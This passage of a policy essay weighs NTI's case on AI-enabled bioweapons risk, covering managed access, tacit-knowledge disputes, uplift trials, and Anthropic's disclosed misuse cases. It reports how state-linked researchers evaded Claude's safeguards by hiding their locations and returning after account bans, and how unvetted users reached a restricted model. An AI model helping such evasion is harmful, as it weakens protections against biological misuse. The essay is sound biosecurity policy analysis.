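The fuller version, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. It divides tools into four levels of risk and sets out how developers could verify that users are legitimate. The checks depend on the tool's level and the kind of access a user wants. Controlling access would also give developers some oversight of how people use a tool, and make it harder to remove other safeguards. A month after publishing the framework, NTI said its next steps were to define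 the risk levels clearly and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access.

Managed access would mainly burden open science. Developers of protein design tools usually release them openly, so that anyone can run, inspect and adapt them. NTI acknowledges this, and one of its framework's two principles is to balance security against equitable access. In NTI's announcement, Yassif said that developers could apply managed access "in a targeted way to the most powerful models". This would spare most users, but it makes the choice of tiers crucial. Lee and colleagues cited a count of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019, and somebody would have to decide which of these tools and their successors belong in the top tier.

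Restricting one tool may also achieve little if another group publishes an equivalent. Teran reported that Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, appeared six months after it, had comparable abilities, and took a quarter of the computing power to train. When companies keep models entirely private, as some now do for commercial reasons, outsiders cannot see what those models can do. NTI conceded in its second scan that this could complicate governance.

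*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a separate proposal for vetting users, tries to limit the burden by relying on universities and other institutions, which already check the researchers they employ. It argues that most designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, which already requires an institution or a formal collaboration. Relying on institutions is sensible for now, although independent researchers would need to find a sponsor. It would work less well in the future NTI expects, because cloud laboratories could let more people test designs without belonging to an institution.

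## Whether the risk is overstated or understated, and how NTI answers

NTI's case for acting now rests on four premises, although NTI does not set them out as a list: that AI gives would-be attackers knowledge they lack, that this lack of knowledge is what stops them, that some people would try, and that the harm could be so large that safeguards should not wait for proof. The worse the possible harm, the less certain anyone needs to be about the first three premises.

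Most critics of this reasoning dispute the general claim without mentioning NTI. The Cambridge trial's researchers cited the statement from NTI's forum, but only to explain what they were testing. NTI's answers therefore come mostly from documents it wrote for other purposes, which do not reply directly on some points.

### Knowledge that attackers lack

The simplest objection is that the knowledge is already available. Abi Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, which does not name NTI, pointed out that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. LLMs make them faster to find, but finding them was never the hard part. RAND's 2024 result fits this view. Some biologists are even more dismissive. Kaelber named Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who are also AI experts and have experience designing synthetic viruses. Kaelber thought that such dismissiveness leads to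 complacency.

NTI comes closest to replying in its Spring 2026 scan, which reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 30% of the bioinformatics problems that a panel of experts could not solve. A model that only repeated public documents would be unlikely to do that. But these were data-analysis problems, and the model solved them alone, so the result doesn't show how much it would help a user. The scan also reported that scientists mostly use LLMs as "thought-partners" to summarise the literature and suggest better questions. That kind of help favours people who can already recognise a good question, so the finding supports NTI's concern about partly trained users more than its concern about novices.

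Expert opinion leans toward NTI's view. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology polled over 100 national security specialists, and 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The poll supports Stiefel's remark about "most experts" better than the statement Stiefel linked to does. But the 70% combines people who think AI already increases the risk with people who only expect it to, and national security specialists may know little about laboratory work.

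Experts also have to rely on old evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists. One of them observed that the research shaping policy that year dated from 2024 and used models created in 2022. This lag is a reason to doubt that reassuring results apply to current models, but it doesn't show that newer results would be alarming.

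### Skill, organisation and the hardest step

Even if AI supplies knowledge, it may not supply what attackers need. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that since the 1980s people have wrongly claimed that new technologies would remove the need for skill. They said it about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and now they say it about AI. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the main obstacles have always been the need for tacit knowledge, the difficulty of integrating the stages of a project, and the need to adapt methods to local conditions.

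The main example is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. It received samples and extensive written protocols for a weapon that a Russian institute had already developed, but its staff could not produce the weapon with these alone. Production took five years. The staff gained the knowledge they lacked only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three additional years of experiments.

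Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge to explain such failures. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of. A team has knowledge that no single member holds, and loses it when the members separate. Organisations have working habits that help or hinder learning, and a secret programme tends to have habits that hinder it because it is trying to avoid detection. A chatbot can describe a technique, but someone without the basic skills can't tell whether the description is right.

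The Soviet case is strong evidence that documents are not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the staff at Stepnogorsk could not ask their documents questions. They needed colleagues who could answer questions and work alongside them, and a chatbot can only answer questions. The plant was also making a weapon in bulk, and some of the later stages Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists may matter less for a disease that spreads between people, the kind NTI fears most. The small number of successful attacks since the 1980s could mean either that the work is hard or that few people have attempted it.

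Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, did attempt it. Olvera wrote that the cult released what it believed was a deadly agent and harmed nobody, because it had made several mistakes. A reader with laboratory experience replied under the essay that the cult had been freakishly incompetent, and that Olvera had exaggerated how much skill routine work takes. One case can't settle whether the cult was typical.

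Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagreed with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, arguing that people overrate tacit knowledge and that safety assessments that rely on it create a false sense of security. RAND published the paper in a series of expert perspectives, not as a sequel to the 2024 experiment. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. Brent and McKelvey used this case and scientists' past efforts to write down how they work with viruses to identify elements of success that an LLM can put into words. They then talked with three models from 2024, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

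That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The bomb is an example from chemistry, where, as Olvera noted, a trace of contamination usually does not matter. In biology, a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours. Accurate guidance also does not guarantee success, since novices in the Cambridge trial had newer models than the three Brent and McKelvey questioned, and few completed the core tasks. In Brent and McKelvey's favour, the trial lasted only one summer, and a fanatic might keep trying for years.

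The two sides' underlying disagreement is about which step of an attack is hardest. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, with the hypothetical chances of success below. Advice from an AI model, however good, raises only the first of these chances.

| | If laboratory work is hardest | If knowledge is hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to do | 50% | 1% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 1% | 50% |
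| Production and release | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of completing all three | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The same chance with perfect advice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

Before AI, almost everyone fails in both columns, so a history of failed attacks can't show which column is right. But perfect advice doubles the chance of success in the first column and multiplies it by 100 in the second. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is right, the first column describes the real world. Brent and McKelvey would object to the table because they think advice can also improve the laboratory step. If advice raised the chance of success at that step from 1% to 10%, the overall chance in the first column would rise tenfold, even with the other steps unchanged.

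Someone with a 1% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a person who never notices a mistake will repeat it every time. The risk may therefore depend largely on whether AI can help a novice work out why an attempt failed. Some of the experts NTI interviewed in 2023 thought it could, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a novice could tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one.

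NTI has taken a position between the two sides without replying directly to either. In its Spring 2026 scan, NTI treated tacit knowledge as a real barrier that automation might remove within a few years. The scan does not mention Brent and McKelvey's paper, which had been out for more than four months. If Brent and McKelvey are right, NTI understates the current risk.

Olvera broadly agrees with NTI about the direction of change. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, specialists have to calibrate automated systems for each new workflow. Olvera also expects legitimate automated laboratories to refuse the most dangerous work, but notes that this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place. This gives NTI a good reason to start early on rules for automated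 laboratories, but a weaker reason to restrict what chatbots say today.

### The misuse cases of September 2026

Uplift matters only if someone wants to use it, and in September 2026 two companies published evidence on whether anyone does. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), released on 8 September, included a single incident in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to Paxton's article for NTI. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which people had used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development.

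The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for other virus research in about an hour. The last two involved toxins, mostly with a stated medical purpose. Anthropic was suspicious because the users had hidden their locations, several of the projects had links to state or military institutions, and one researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

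Some of this has an innocent explanation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, so any scientist there who wants to use it has to hide. Anthropic pointed out that thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed their work was basic or defensive, so a harmless stated purpose is weak evidence that the work is harmless. That is true, but it also means that almost nothing in a conversation with Claude could clear a researcher of suspicion.

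The amount of help Claude gave varied. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic's safeguards kept the researcher on its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. The toxin work went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from recreating known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that the cases were evidence that state-linked researchers wanted to use Claude for sensitive work and routinely evaded its controls, but not evidence of an imminent threat that Claude had made worse.

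Press coverage was less careful. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "several potential plots", but also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper it was "an incredibly nuanced situation".

Stiefel argued in a piece for NTI the day after Anthropic's disclosure that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. Stiefel was most encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the activity, and called the risks manageable because companies, researchers and governments were investing in safeguards. But Stiefel also wrote that there was now "clear evidence" that some actors would try to misuse AI. Anthropic's five cases support that claim if misuse means breaking a company's rules to do risky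 research, but the one case from Google is better evidence that some actors would try to build a weapon.

"Manageable" is also optimistic. Anthropic closed one operator's accounts in May, and the operator was back within days. Anthropic could report only the cases it found, so its record of disruption can't show how many it missed. None of the five cases involved a novice. They are relevant to what AI does for trained people with laboratories, whom the uplift trials have barely studied.

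In an article published two weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, Paxton implies that better detection would solve only part of the problem. The same tools serve medicine and weapons, so someone's use of them is almost no evidence of intent. Anthropic had tried to infer intent by combining technical signs with context, such as a user's country and institution. Paxton argues that a state's intent forms outside the laboratory, in its long-term strategy and its pursuit of security, prestige or political survival. It is not obvious that a state would want biological weapons, which are cheap and potentially devastating but slow and unpredictable.

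Paxton was more worried about how the United States and China see each other. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, Paxton argued that leaders act more on their reading of ambiguous signals than on facts, and usually assume the worst. American politicians and AI executives want to keep China from sharing in the gains from advanced AI, while prominent figures warn that the same technology could end humanity. China could reasonably see the combination as a threat, and might reconsider whether the United States wants biological weapons. Each side's defensive steps could then alarm the other, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

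This is a theory of how a danger could develop, and Paxton offered no evidence that Chinese leaders had changed their minds. If the theory is right, Stiefel's safeguards do not address the danger, because a company can't reassure a rival government by blocking users. Paxton looked instead to that day's summit between Presidents Trump and Xi as a chance to begin filling a gap in leadership. The argument also complicates safeguards that depend on a user's nationality, because a rival may see them as part of an attempt to exclude it.

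### Acting before proof

NTI argues that the possible harm is too large to wait for certainty. In its simplest form, the argument multiplies the size of a harm by its probability to get an expected loss. The scenario in NTI's 2025 tabletop exercise was a pandemic with 60 million deaths. If a safeguard reduced the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, it would save an average of 600 lives a year. An uplift trial would never detect a reduction that small, so a null result doesn't refute NTI's argument.

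But by the same calculation, a safeguard would do more harm than good if it slowed medical research enough to cause more than 600 additional deaths a year. Nobody knows how many lives a safeguard would save or how many deaths it would cause by slowing research. A large enough imagined harm can seem to justify almost any restriction, so the argument needs some estimate of how probable that harm is, which depends on the other three premises.

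NTI acknowledged in its Spring 2026 scan, drawing on interviews, that model safeguards "often restrict benevolent use". It did not estimate how much research this delays. Anthropic disclosed that it had examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A complete block would therefore mostly have stopped harmless work, even among users Anthropic had reason to watch.

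Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected to treating regulation as the first response. Rules based on worst cases can restrict useful technology while missing the real obstacles to building a weapon, and some of the biosecurity projects that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 were costly and ineffective. The Federation of American Scientists cited BioWatch, a US programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, as an example of how such projects can fail. Its false alarms, often caused by naturally occurring microbes, undermined trust in the programme.

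Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists manage to do with AI before governments write rules for it, and wants governments in the meantime to strengthen export controls and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Even the threat of an inspection can make a secret programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy some of its stock. Like NTI, then, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports taking precautions before there is proof that AI gives attackers much help. They disagree mainly about whether those precautions should target AI.

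Kaelber argued that medical uses of AI design tools are likely to arrive before harmful ones, and that any decision to hold the technology back has to take their benefits into account. Kaelber also thought that slowing the most advanced models or strengthening their safeguards would probably do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. Kaelber saw the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses as the best defence. That ability would save lives whether the next outbreak was natural or deliberate, and whether or not AI played any part, so building it needs much less proof than restricting research does.

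Neither Stiefel's article nor the Spring 2026 scan addresses the criticism that precautions built around worst cases have wasted money before. Stiefel responds to the concern about research by arguing that dual-use risks call for safeguards and monitoring, not for stopping the work. In practice NTI's answer is managed access, which would put most of the burden on users of the most powerful tools. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from the toxin cases. It said that because filters can't determine a scientist's intent, it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has checked. Checking users has limits too. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted cybersecurity partners, but NTI's scan noted reports that others had gained access within days of the announcement.
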